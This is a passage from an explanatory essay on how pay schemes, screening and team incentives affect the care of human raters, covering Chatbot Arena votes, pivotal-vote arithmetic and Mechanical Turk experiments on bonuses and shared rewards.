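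The top of the ranking can depend on even fewer votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two particular votes out of 57,477 put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Visitors may have voted carelessly or preferred the weaker model's answer. On MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert raters, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

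Careless voting by the public need not explain this difference. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on professional basketball, where votes don't decide the results, and removing 17 games out of 109,892 was enough to change the top team. The check also looks for the most damaging votes to remove, whereas removing two votes at random would hardly ever matter. The result mostly shows that the leading models were very close, which is a reason to read the ranges rather than the ranks.

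The best evidence on whether voters have become more careless comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. Voters became harsher, and the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at about 67% throughout 2024, whereas growing carelessness would have pulled it towards 50%.

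A steady 67% doesn't show how many votes were careless all along. Every voter could have been careful, with 67% preferring the stronger model, or 10% could have clicked at random while nearly 69% of the rest preferred it.

In the study, visitors' standards for an acceptable answer drifted, but their choices between two answers did not. A rater who likes everything can give every ferry in the game a high score, but on Arena she still has to pick a winner or call a tie. The generosity that made keen raters less accurate in the game should therefore do less harm in a pairwise vote.

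### Careless, undecided or unable to tell

Sorting careless votes from honest ones is hard because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge chatbot answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. Their agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and it was below zero on several criteria.

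Zhao and colleagues suggest finding careless voters by comparing each visitor's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people agree more about models than about individual answers. This requires many votes per person, so it might catch careless people who vote often but can't catch those who vote only a few times. Most visitors cast very few votes. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, or about 70 each, while the other 99% averaged two or three.

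Other voters read carefully but still miss factual errors. In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that votes may not reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow. It used automated search agents to check more than two million claims from the models' answers. In ordinary text conversations, an answer contained about five checkable claims and 87% of claims were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models that visitors preferred were only slightly more accurate than others. The site now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%.

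This division of labour makes economic sense. A visitor who spent ten minutes checking five claims would get nothing for it. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, at an annual rate it put at $100 million in June 2026, so it loses business if its rankings stop being credible. It is like Shleifer and Vishny's large shareholder, whose share of the gain is big enough to cover the cost of some checking.

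Surge AI, which supplies paid raters and so has an interest in the comparison with unpaid ones, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. A disagreement doesn't prove that the voter was wrong. The stronger model also keeps winning two thirds of the votes, which would not happen if most votes were close to random.

### The chance that one vote decides

Even a visitor who cares about the ranking has little reason to vote carefully if her vote won't affect it. To see how little, treat two models' contest as a simple majority vote. N other people vote, where N is even, and each prefers the first model with probability p. Her vote decides the contest only if the others split exactly in half. The chance of that is

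C(N, N/2) × p^(N/2) × (1 − p)^(N/2)

where C(N, N/2) is the number of ways to choose which half of the voters favour the first model. In an even contest, p is one half, and Stirling's approximation for large factorials reduces the expression to about √(2/(πN)). With 10,000 other voters, that is 0.8%. The chance falls with the square root of N, so a hundred times as many voters make it only ten times smaller.

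In an uneven contest, the chance is also multiplied by [4p(1 − p)]^(N/2). The bracketed term is below one unless p is exactly one half, and raising it to the power of 5,000 brings it close to zero even for a small lead.

| Voters who prefer the first model | 100 other voters | 10,000 other voters |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 51% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 4.8% | about 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 67% | 0.02% | about 1 in 10²⁶⁹ |

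The last row is close to the average contest that Chen and colleagues measured. With 10,000 voters, the vote would typically split 6,700 to 3,300, with chance variation of about 50 votes either way.

A visitor usually doesn't know how even the contest is, so these numbers are less relevant to her. If she considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, her chance of casting the deciding vote is exactly 1/(N + 1), or about 0.01% with 10,000 other voters.

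Suppose that reading both answers properly takes a voter 40 cents' worth of effort. Even if her vote decides the contest, careful reading improves the outcome only half the time, because a coin flip would be right the other half. In an even contest with 10,000 other voters, ranking the two models correctly would have to be worth $100 to her personally before reading was worth the effort. If she has no idea how even the contest is, it would have to be worth about $8,000. When voters do split evenly, the two models are about equally popular, so it matters least which one ranks first.

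Every vote moves Arena's scores slightly, unlike in a simple majority vote. But if 10,000 people have split evenly between two models, one more vote changes the gap between their scores by about 0.03 points, and the site would already show the two as tied.

### Why people vote with care anyway

The steady two-thirds share for stronger models suggests that many visitors do read the answers, perhaps partly because they want the information. A visitor who asks how to fix her bicycle reads both replies to learn how, and by the time she votes she knows which one helped. Like the ferry passenger, she has made the effort for her own benefit. Someone who types a throwaway question just to try the site has less reason to read the replies.

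Visitors get another small reward when they see the models' names after voting, but any vote reveals the names, including a random one. Like the bonus in the ferry game, the reveal is a selective incentive to take part and doesn't encourage careful voting.

Volunteers may also contribute more when told that their contributions count. *Using Social Psychology to Motivate Contributions to Online Communities* (Beenen, Ling and colleagues, 2004) reports two field experiments on MovieLens, a website that recommends films from its members' ratings. The researchers reminded members in the first experiment that their contributions were unique and described the benefits of rating, and in the second they set members individual or group goals. Members contributed more when told that their ratings were unique and when given specific, challenging goals, but some of the researchers' other predictions failed.

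The effect of uniqueness fits the arithmetic of public goods. If ten people have given a film an average of three stars, one five-star rating raises the average by 0.18. If 10,000 people have rated it, the same rating raises it by 0.0002. A member who is one of the few to have seen an obscure film has more influence on its average, and a reminder may only make her aware of this.

However, the MovieLens experiments tried to increase the number of contributions, not their accuracy. A similar message on Arena might bring in more votes without making anyone read more closely. It would be most likely to encourage care on specialised questions, where few other visitors know enough to spot a wrong answer and one informed vote is a larger share of the evidence.

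## Flat pay and individual bonuses in experiments on Mechanical Turk

A paid rater rarely needs the answer herself, unlike a visitor to Arena who may read two answers closely because she wants to fix her bicycle. The rater's care therefore depends more on her pay and on what she thinks will happen if she rushes. Researchers have tested this on Mechanical Turk by giving many workers the same task and randomly assigning them to different pay schemes. Without random assignment, a well-paid task would attract different people from a badly paid one, and researchers couldn't tell whether the pay or the people made the difference.

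### Fourteen schemes and a three-cent bonus

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, paid workers $0.30 to answer five questions about the content of a website. Of the 2,055 who finished, a control group received only the fee and plain instructions, and the rest worked under one of fourteen financial or social schemes. The control group answered an average of 2.08 of the five questions correctly, or 42%.

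Only two schemes had a statistically significant effect. One used the wording of the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a guess at what others will say, then favours answers that are more common than people predicted. It added 0.47 correct answers. The other, a threatened penalty for disagreeing with the majority, added 0.46. Either scheme raised the score to about 51%.

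If these two estimates were about as precise as the one for the team bonus, both effects were roughly three standard errors from zero. That would be hard to explain by chance, even though with fourteen comparisons there is a fair chance of getting one significant result by luck alone.

The truth serum was only a framing, though. Workers read that "surprisingly common" answers would improve their chance of a bonus, but they could not calculate by how much. The gain may have come from workers having to think about how others would answer, which makes it harder to click without reading the question.

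Another scheme offered a bonus that depended on a team's results. It added 0.22 correct answers, with a standard error of 0.15. The plausible range, from slightly below zero to about 0.5, includes both no effect and an effect as large as the truth serum's.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, point out that the bonus for good work was only three cents, which pays for 18 seconds of extra effort at $6 an hour. A worker's country of residence made more difference than any scheme, with workers in India scoring significantly lower than those in the United States. Language or familiarity with the websites could explain the gap, and a bonus would not change either.

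### Twenty planted typos

Ho and colleagues offered more money for a task with a clearer measure of quality. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 common spelling mistakes. The fee was $0.50, which came to about $6 an hour for someone making a reasonable effort.

After accepting the proofreading task, each worker was randomly assigned to one of six groups. Two groups got only the fee. Two got an extra $1 however many typos they found. The last two could earn an extra $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Within each pair, one group was also told that they would get paid if they found at least one typo. Since every article had a typo in its first few lines, this practically guaranteed that their work would be accepted.

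The table compares the average number of typos found with the average for workers who got only the fee and had no guarantee. The middle figure in the last column is derived from the other reported differences.

| Pay | No guarantee | Guaranteed acceptance |
|---|---:|---:|
| $0.50 only | 0 | −1.5 |
| Extra $1 for everyone | +1.3 | about 0 |
| Extra $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | no significant change |

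The bonus worked as well as the unconditional $1 raise but cost less. Average pay was $0.97 with the bonus and $1.50 with the raise, so slightly under half the workers earned the bonus. Each additional typo found cost about 36 cents with the bonus and 77 cents with the raise.

Guaranteeing payment lowered the quality of work about as much as an extra dollar raised it. A worker whose work is rejected loses her fee, and her approval rating falls. Workers on flat pay therefore behave as if their pay depended on quality, even when nobody has mentioned a standard. Ho and colleagues call this implicit performance-based payment. It suggests that the flat-fee rater in the 50-cent example, who loses nothing by guessing, is an extreme case, because real raters usually suspect that somebody might check their work.

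In a second round, the researchers varied the target and the size of the bonus. Workers found 1.1 more typos when the target was 25% of the typos that others had found, and 1.2 more when it was 75%, though the 25% result was only marginally significant. A target of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, but across the full range of bonus sizes, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found.

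To earn the bonus, some workers had to find five typos, and others had to find 25% as many as their colleagues had found. The second group found 1.9 more typos than the first, even though the article contained only 20 and their target was therefore at most five. They didn't know how many typos there were, so they couldn't tell when they had done enough. A company that states its minimum requirement too exactly may get little more than that from its workers.

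### What workers believe about rejection

To explain these results, Ho and colleagues adapted the standard economic model of a worker whose effort the payer can't see. The worker picks the quality q that gives her the highest value of

U(q) = p × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the fee, b is the bonus and c(q) is the effort it takes her to reach that quality. The two probabilities are her own beliefs, because her decision depends on what she expects, even if the company accepts everything.

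Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worker can skim an article or read it closely, and that she would want at least 40 cents for the extra effort of reading closely. She thinks the company rejects 35% of careless work and 5% of careful work. With a fee of 50 cents, close reading raises her expected pay by 15 cents (30% of 50 cents), so she skims. With a fee of $1.50, it raises her expected pay by 45 cents, so she reads closely. If the company guarantees acceptance, close reading adds nothing to her pay at any fee.

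A $1 bonus can have the same effect as the raise. If the worker expects to earn it 60% of the time with careful work and 20% of the time without, it adds 40 cents to the original 15 cents, which is enough to get her to read. A five-cent bonus would add only two cents. A $1 bonus with an impossible target would add almost nothing, because she wouldn't expect to earn it either way.

One result doesn't fit the model, which implies that a raise should have no effect on workers who are certain of getting paid. Among workers with guaranteed acceptance, those offered the extra dollar found about 1.5 more typos, as large an increase as among workers without a guarantee. Ho and colleagues did not report a test of that difference. Perhaps workers didn't fully trust the guarantee, or perhaps they worked harder because they considered the pay generous.

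The researchers tested whether gratitude for a surprise explained the effect of higher pay. In a new task, workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures and decided whether the two pictures were identical. Some knew from the start that they would earn $1.50. Others accepted the task for $0.50 and then learned that they would get another dollar. Both groups did better than workers who got only $0.50, and the surprise made no significant difference. This comparison can't rule out that workers respond to generous pay they know about in advance. A fourth group, who could earn $1 on top of the $0.50 by getting 80% of the pairs right, did better than all the others.

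### Tasks on which trying harder doesn't help

Bonuses did not help on two other tasks. In one, 220 workers copied out handwritten text, and those on flat pay already got 95% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Those on flat pay got only 75% of the words right, but a $1 bonus for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference. Workers probably couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened.

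Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better with a reasonable amount of extra effort. They suggest that a company run a small pilot on flat pay before offering a bonus, to check whether workers who take longer do better. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. They found no significant relationship in the handwriting and audio tasks.

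The pilot is cheap, but it can mislead. Someone who is used to an accent may transcribe a recording quickly and well, while someone who struggles replays it five times and still gets it wrong. Comparing the two makes extra time look useless even if it helps each of them. Extra time can also look useful when it isn't, if conscientious workers happen to be both slower and better spellers. A company could avoid both problems by giving randomly chosen workers more time or a trial bonus. Four tasks are a small basis for a general rule, although the rule is consistent with an earlier review of 74 laboratory studies that Ho and colleagues cite.

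### Why other experiments found that pay didn't matter

In an experiment that Mason and Watts published in 2009, people had to reorder shuffled traffic-camera photos taken two seconds apart, which is hard when traffic is slow. According to the Penn Gazette's report on a talk by Watts, pay was clearly related to how much work people agreed to do but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

Ho and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to beliefs about rejection. The earlier workers may have learned from extra instructions what would count as acceptable, so higher pay gave them no reason to exceed it. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) mention another possible reason in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*. Mason and Watts let people do as many tasks as they liked, and a worker on a fixed fee per task earns more by doing each one at the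 lowest acceptable quality and moving on to the next.

A raise doesn't help in that case because hasty work still pays better. Suppose hasty work takes five minutes and the company accepts 65% of it, while careful work takes ten minutes and the company accepts 95%. At 50 cents a task, a hasty worker earns $3.90 an hour and a careful one $2.85. At $1.50 a task, they earn $11.70 and $8.55. The raise increases the money lost to a rejection, but it increases the value of the time saved by the same proportion. For careful work to pay better, the company would have to reject more than half the hasty work. The proofreaders could do the task only once, so they couldn't use the time they saved to earn the same fee again. Raters on long projects usually can.

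Yin and colleagues tested bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents on top of a fee of one cent per task. Workers either clicked alternating buttons as fast as they could for three minutes or looked for five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus affected neither quality nor effort. But every group was offered a bonus, and the smallest was four times the fee, so even that may have been enough to get workers to do their best.

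| Experiment | Fee | Quality bonus | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | $0.30 | $0.03 | little effect, except for the penalty for disagreement |
| Ho and colleagues, typos | $0.50 | $0.05 | little or no effect |
| Ho and colleagues, typos | $0.50 | $1.00 | 1.2 to 1.3 more typos found |
| Yin and colleagues | $0.01 | $0.04 to $0.32 | no difference between sizes |

Together, the results suggest that a bonus helps only once it is large enough for workers to notice, and that further increases eventually add little. The tasks differed too much to determine either threshold precisely.

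Yin and colleagues also found that workers compare a bonus with the previous one. Each worker did two tasks in a row. When the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, the number of differences workers spotted in the picture task dropped from the first task to the second by 0.6 more than it did for workers who were offered 4 cents both times. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 improved performance by a smaller amount. The researchers kept only workers who could say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, so the effect may be weaker among less attentive workers. Still, the result is a reason not to start a project with a generous bonus and then cut it.

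### By the task or by the hour

Hourly pay seems preferable because raters gain nothing by rushing. Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a page of advice to the firm's clients, generally recommends it, at least at the start of a project, arguing that saving 10% on each piece of data isn't worth the risk of having to retrain a model. Mercor sells this labour, so its advice is not neutral, but the reasoning matches the experiments. Raters paid by the hour may gain by working slowly, however, which helps to explain why Mercor tracks their time.

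But piece rates don't always damage quality. In a field experiment in an online labour market, Fest and colleagues (2019) found that performance pay strongly increased the amount of work people did without making it less accurate, although they could easily have traded accuracy for speed. High and low piece rates worked equally well.

The form of pay also affects who takes the job. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, let data-entry workers choose between a piece rate and a fixed wage that he varied at random. He found evidence of both moral hazard and adverse selection. Adverse selection here means that fixed wages disproportionately attract people who would produce less anyway. A company that switches its raters to hourly pay might therefore want to hire more selectively.

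### Choosing and training raters

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, argue that choosing and training workers does more for data quality than paying them for results. They collected 68,000 judgements under 34 combinations of task and method, with 40 workers in each combination making 50 judgements each. Depending on the task, workers estimated how many people were in a photo, rated how positive a tweet was, picked out the word in a list that didn't belong, or judged whether a tweet was credible.

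For the first three tasks, some workers had to answer four of five questions correctly on a reading test. Others went through examples of the task and then had to get eight of ten practice items right. A third group did both. Within each group, half the workers could double their pay by closely matching the most common answers. Screening and training generally improved the results. The bonus helped only in the simplest conditions and made a negligible difference once workers had passed the tests. On the more subjective tasks, control groups were right about 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 65% to 90% for screened or trained workers.

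Part of this gain may be a gain in effort. Someone who plans to click at random is unlikely to sit through a training exercise and would almost certainly fail it. The tests therefore remove careless people as well as people who can't do the work, and we can't tell from the experiment how much removing each group contributed to the gain. Mitra and colleagues also treated 50 judgements by one worker as 50 independent pieces of evidence, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

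The last task, judging credibility, is often cited against complicated bonus schemes. All its workers passed both tests, then judged either tweets or other workers' assessments. A bonus for matching the majority did best, the truth serum did worst, and a competition and a second round of review came in between. But this ranking counted an answer as correct if it matched the crowd, which is what the majority bonus paid workers to do. When the researchers compared the answers with those of three librarians, they found no significant difference. They also had no group that passed both tests and judged tweets directly without a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the bonuses were useless.

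Screening and training cost less than bonuses or second reviews. A test takes each rater a few minutes once, whereas a bonus or a second review adds to the cost of every item. On a project with thousands of items per rater, the test adds almost nothing to the cost per item. In Tchernichovski and colleagues' ferry game, admitting only workers with excellent records nearly doubled accuracy, which also suggests that selection can help a lot. But a rater who passes a test can still start guessing months later if nobody is checking their work.

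### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a more recent test on a task closer to judging AI output. On Prolific, another online marketplace, 2,784 people checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the mistakes. Everyone earned £1.95, and half could also win £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

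The bonus did not improve accuracy, possibly because it was too small. An average participant had a 10% chance of winning, with an expected value of 7.5 pence, or less than 4% of the fee. Even if careful checking doubled that chance, it would add only another 7.5 pence to her expected pay. The incentive was therefore closer to the three-cent bonus of 2011 than to the $1 bonus of 2015.

Beck and colleagues think it more likely that participants were already trying, and the kinds of mistakes they missed support this. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. Even if everyone else had caught every wrong digit, at most 36% of participants could have been flipping coins. But when recognising a mistake required understanding the rules for counting emissions, participants caught only 31%, well below the 50% expected from coin-flipping.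 Most of them presumably found the number in the table and accepted it because they didn't know how to recognise the mistake.

Better instructions might fix that, though a bonus can't. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) found in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* that clear rules and higher pay both improve annotators' performance. A company can explain in detail what a good judgement is without revealing how many bad ones it will tolerate, so this finding doesn't contradict the typo experiment, in which workers did worse when they knew exactly how little they had to find.

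The pilot test leaves it unclear whether effort improved accuracy on this task. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, but slower participants were more accurate once Beck and colleagues grouped participants by time and controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions. A company looking only at the simple correlation would have concluded that effort made no difference.

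Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more mistakes than the other participants, but they also marked fewer correct figures as wrong. Participants who liked AI and automation missed more mistakes than sceptical ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Offering the bonus made no overall difference to the results.

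Changing only the wording of pay also seems to have little effect on performance. Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke (2026), in *Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing*, tested automated praise and different descriptions of performance pay on more than 5,500 crowdworkers. Messages such as "Great work!" made people more satisfied with the job, but neither praise nor wording affected performance much. Describing pay as something workers could lose worked somewhat better than describing it as something they could gain. That fits the 2011 experiment, in which the penalty for disagreement had a significant effect and the equivalent reward didn't, but the small difference here makes a large effect from wording alone seem less likely.

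Researchers often choose bonuses without much thought, which makes results like these harder to compare. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with an AI. In 47 of them, the researchers paid both a fee and a bonus. They mostly set the fees by rule of thumb and didn't explain the amounts.

### From typos to long AI answers

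Whether a bonus would help with long chatbot answers depends on what the rater has to find. Invented references and wrong sums are much like planted typos, because a rater who rereads the answer or looks up more claims will catch more of them. A company could plant such errors and pay raters for finding them. In an older experiment by Harris, which Ho and colleagues cite, workers judged the relevance of CVs, which also means reading a document and forming an opinion. Bonuses for quality improved their performance and increased the time they took.

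Careful preference judgements are harder to reward than careful proofreading because judgements about language usually have no clearly correct label, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) note in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Suppose the company pays $1 whenever a rater picks the answer that most careful raters prefer. If 80% of them prefer it, reading the answers raises her chance of the bonus from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30 cents. If only 60% prefer it, reading is worth 10 cents. Neither amount covers the 40 cents of effort in the earlier example. A single comparison also shows very little about a rater's care, while a single article shows a good deal about a proofreader's because her score can range from 0 to 20 typos. A bonus for preferences would therefore have to depend on many comparisons.

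The audio task is the better guide for questions that need expertise, such as those about drug dosages. For these, testing raters' knowledge before assigning the work would help the company more than offering a bonus. Companies should also be careful about asking for a written explanation only when a rater finds fault with an answer. In the emissions experiment, just having to type a number made people object less often, and writing a paragraph takes far more effort.

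Some projects already combine individual bonuses with expert checks. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a set of office tasks for testing AI agents, measured how long people take to do the same work. Experts reviewed each finished piece, and the top quarter of workers with valid work earned 1.5 times the base daily salary. Points for speed counted only if the first submission passed, so a worker who rushed could lose all her points for the task. There was no group on flat pay, so the effect of the bonus is unknown. The method also relies on experts who can recognise acceptable work, and no such experts exist for many preference judgements.

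## Paying crowd workers as a team

When a company can't recognise a careless preference judgement, the rater's colleagues might help if they can see her work. Team pay gives them a reason to care about its quality, but it also weakens everyone's incentive to work hard, because under an equal split among N raters, a rater keeps only 1/N of what her extra effort adds. Shaw and colleagues' small team bonus had no clear effect either way. Later experiments tested shared rewards more directly, using various rules for dividing the money.

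### Pooling the fees

In *CrowdCO-OP*, Fan, Gadiraju and Checco (2020) set up a kind of cooperative for Mechanical Turk workers. They recruited five groups of 50, whose members could each do up to 152 short tasks over 20 days at 5 to 15 cents a task. The tasks included looking up people's middle names, deciding whether two shop listings described the same product, and judging whether a document was relevant to a topic. Two groups earned ordinary piece rates. In the other three, the researchers pooled all the fees and divided them according to how long each member had worked.

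This rule weakens the incentive to work hard about as much as an equal split does. Suppose 50 people work for an hour each and would normally earn $6 at piece rates. If one of them works at half speed, the pool falls from $300 to $297 and her pay falls from $6 to $5.94. At piece rates she would have lost $3. But pooling also removes the incentive to rush, since a worker who clicks through a task in one second collects the full fee at piece rates and almost nothing from the pool.

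The table compares the two groups that could see the fee for each task.

| | Piece rate | Shared pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks completed | 3,688 | 3,456 |
| Accuracy, all tasks | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy, middle names | 76.0% | 86.6% |
| Average time, middle names | 128 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Accuracy, relevance to a topic | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| Tasks finished in under a second | 575 | 95 |

Sharing had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks or on overall accuracy. On the middle-name and product-matching tasks, which take some effort, pool members spent longer and were significantly more accurate. On the relevance task, probably the closest of the five to judging a chatbot's answer, the difference was too small to count as evidence of an effect.

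Fan and colleagues also looked for free-riders, defined as workers with long working times and poor accuracy, and found none. This finding offers limited reassurance because the researchers accepted every submission. A careless answer brought the pool as much money as a good one, so other members had no financial reason to object to it. Workers also read about the pay scheme before deciding whether to join, so people who disliked sharing could stay away. In the pool group, 64% had less than six months' experience on Mechanical Turk, compared with 36% in the piece-rate group. Differences in who joined may therefore explain some of the gap in accuracy.

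One of the pool groups could see how much other members were earning per hour. It completed 2,577 tasks, against 1,519 in a pool group without this display, and was slightly less accurate, though neither difference was statistically significant. The group with the display finished 228 tasks in under a second and got 36% of them right, while the other group finished 24 that quickly. Fan and colleagues suspect that the displayed wage, which averaged $7.16 an hour on the first day, attracted cheaters. The display couldn't reveal who was slacking, because everyone in a pool earns the same hourly wage.

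### Dividing a bonus among three people

d'Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019), in *Paying CrowdWorkers for Collaborative Work*, let workers see exactly what their teammates had done. Each of 132 workers transcribed 14 short podcast clips in real time, without pausing or replaying them. The researchers put her in a virtual team with two earlier participants, whose saved transcripts they reused. On top of a $1.75 fee, the team earned five cents for every ten words that at least one member typed correctly.

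The researchers divided this bonus equally, by each member's share of correct words, or by the Shapley value. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the amount a member adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. For this task, that means splitting the money for each word among the people who typed it. In a fourth condition, meant to be unfair, the worst typist got half the bonus.

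Suppose Ana types 40 words correctly. Bea types 20 of those words, and Cleo types 20 that neither of the others caught. Together they type 60 different words and earn 30 cents.

| | Equal | Proportional | Shapley |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana, 40 words | 10 cents | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| Bea, 20 words Ana also typed | 10 cents | 7.5 cents | 5 cents |
| Cleo, 20 words nobody else typed | 10 cents | 7.5 cents | 10 cents |

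A word that nobody else caught adds half a cent to the bonus. The person who typed it keeps a third of that under an equal split and all of it under the Shapley value. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's result about teams, which applies when only the team's total output is visible. Here the researchers had an accurate transcript and knew who had typed each word, so the proportional and Shapley splits work much like individual bonuses. A company collecting preference judgements would have no equivalent of the transcript.

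Workers rated the proportional and Shapley splits as significantly fairer than the equal split, which they rated about as badly as the deliberately unfair one. Workers who outperformed their teammates were especially unhappy with equal shares. A company that splits pay equally among its raters may therefore lose its best ones, even if nobody puts in less effort.

The effect of the pay split on effort is unclear. Between the first clip and the last, workers improved by 5.0 correct words with equal shares, 5.9 with proportional shares, 7.3 with the Shapley value and 4.7 with the unfair split. None of the differences was statistically significant. With only about 30 workers in each condition, the gap between Shapley and equal shares has a standard error of roughly 1.5 words, so the true gap could be zero or as much as five words, a fifth of the average score.

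d'Eon and colleagues had no group of workers who earned bonuses purely for their own results, so we can't tell whether sharing made people slacken. And since the teammates had already finished, they had no chance to complain about a slacker or to work harder in response to a good colleague.

### A prize for the best team

Another way to pay a team is to have it compete for a prize. In *From Crowds to Collaborators* (2014), Boudreau, Gaule and colleagues randomly assigned 260 skilled programmers to 52 teams of five. Over ten days, the teams wrote software to choose the contents of a medical kit for NASA space missions. They competed in groups of four, and only some groups had a cash prize, which was $1,000 for the winning team. Members of the teams competing for cash voted on how to divide it, and the researchers used the average of their votes.

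Programmers without a cash prize reported working 5.8 hours on average, and those with one reported 12.5. The prize therefore bought about 134 extra hours from each group of 20 people, at roughly $7.50 an hour. It didn't make them communicate more. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the researchers assigned the prize to whole groups, and there were only 13 groups. They also didn't compare these programmers with people competing alone, who might have worked even harder.

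People also worked more when their teammates were visibly active. Each additional message from the rest of the team was associated with about seven more minutes of work, while the hours that teammates put in had no separate effect. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to effort they can observe. But nobody randomised the messages, so lively teams may have had something else in common that explains the extra work. Riedl and Woolley (2017) found in *Teams vs. Crowds* that teams performed better when their activity came in bursts and their members exchanged more diverse information. Both matter a lot when people build software together, but probably much less when they produce separate ratings.

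A team prize can give raters a stronger incentive than a share of the output, but a weaker one if one team is far ahead. Suppose a company has $1,000 for ten raters in two teams of five. It can split 10% of the value of a $10,000 dataset equally among the ten, or it can pay the whole $1,000 to the better team, which gives each winner $200. If an extra hour of careful reading adds $40 to the value of the dataset, it earns the rater 40 cents under the first plan. If that hour also raises her team's chance of winning by two percentage points, it earns her an expected $4 under the second. If one team is far ahead, the same hour might change the odds by only a tenth of a percentage point, and she would gain an expected 20 cents.

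A prize can thus be a much stronger incentive than a share, but only while the contest is close. *Team Incentives*, which reports an experiment in a firm where workers chose their own teams, is consistent with this. A prize tournament raised average productivity by 24%, and all of the gain came from teams that were already among the most productive. Publishing rankings without a prize cut average productivity by 14%, entirely because of teams at the bottom. Both schemes led people to team up with others of similar ability instead of with their friends, which the researchers think can weaken the social ties that had kept people working.

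Competitions between teams also produced large gains in trials with more than 1,100 crowd workers. The aim was to get more work for the money, but a team can complete more tasks without reading any of them more carefully. To reward care with a prize, a company must be able to tell which team's ratings are better.

### What colleagues can do about slackers

People sometimes put in less effort when they work in teams. In an online crisis-mapping task with 47 teams of up to 32 people, team members put in less effort than people who worked alone, partly by picking easier sub-tasks. The largest teams still did better than the same number of independent workers, because the gains from collaboration outweighed the lost effort. Raters who judge separate items have little to gain from collaboration, so those gains would not make up for lost effort.

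In *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992), Kandel and Lazear asked why profit-sharing might motivate anyone in a sizeable organisation. They examined how it interacts with shame, guilt, norms, empathy and monitoring by colleagues. A simple way to see what these can add is to put them into the earlier model of raters who share the proceeds, where a rater stops once the effort of another hour, ke, equals her share of its value, v/N. Suppose that she also feels s dollars' worth of discomfort for every hour by which she falls short of what her colleagues expect. She now stops reading when

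ke = v/N + s

which gives e = (v/N + s)/k, as long as that is less than what they expect.

In the earlier example, with v = $40, k = $4 and ten raters, she reads for only one hour. If her colleagues expect the efficient ten hours and s is $16, she reads for five. For her to read for all ten, s would have to be $36. In a pool of 10,000, it would have to be just under $40. That is only slightly more pressure than in a team of ten, but it's far harder to produce in a large pool.

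A rater can feel guilty about a guess that nobody noticed, but she has no reason to feel ashamed unless somebody might find out. Shame therefore depends on colleagues being able to see her work, and probably also on her caring what they think.

Somebody also has to apply the peer pressure, and raters can free-ride on that too. Suppose one rater's guessing costs her team $100, split equally among its members. In a team of five, each colleague loses $20, which may be enough to justify an awkward conversation. In a pool of 10,000, each loses a cent and would rather leave the conversation to somebody else. Peer pressure is most plausible where colleagues notice slacking without looking for it, and where complaining is easy or they are annoyed enough to do it anyway.

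Anonymous peer monitoring may be enough to prevent free-riding in a team. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti built a virtual workplace in the laboratory and found that free-riding was pervasive under team pay, as Holmstrom predicted. When they let people monitor one another, they found strong evidence that peer pressure can solve the problem, even though the monitoring was anonymous and people couldn't meet or threaten each other. This is the most encouraging result for online raters, who work under similar restrictions.

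### A bonus for 35,000 airline workers

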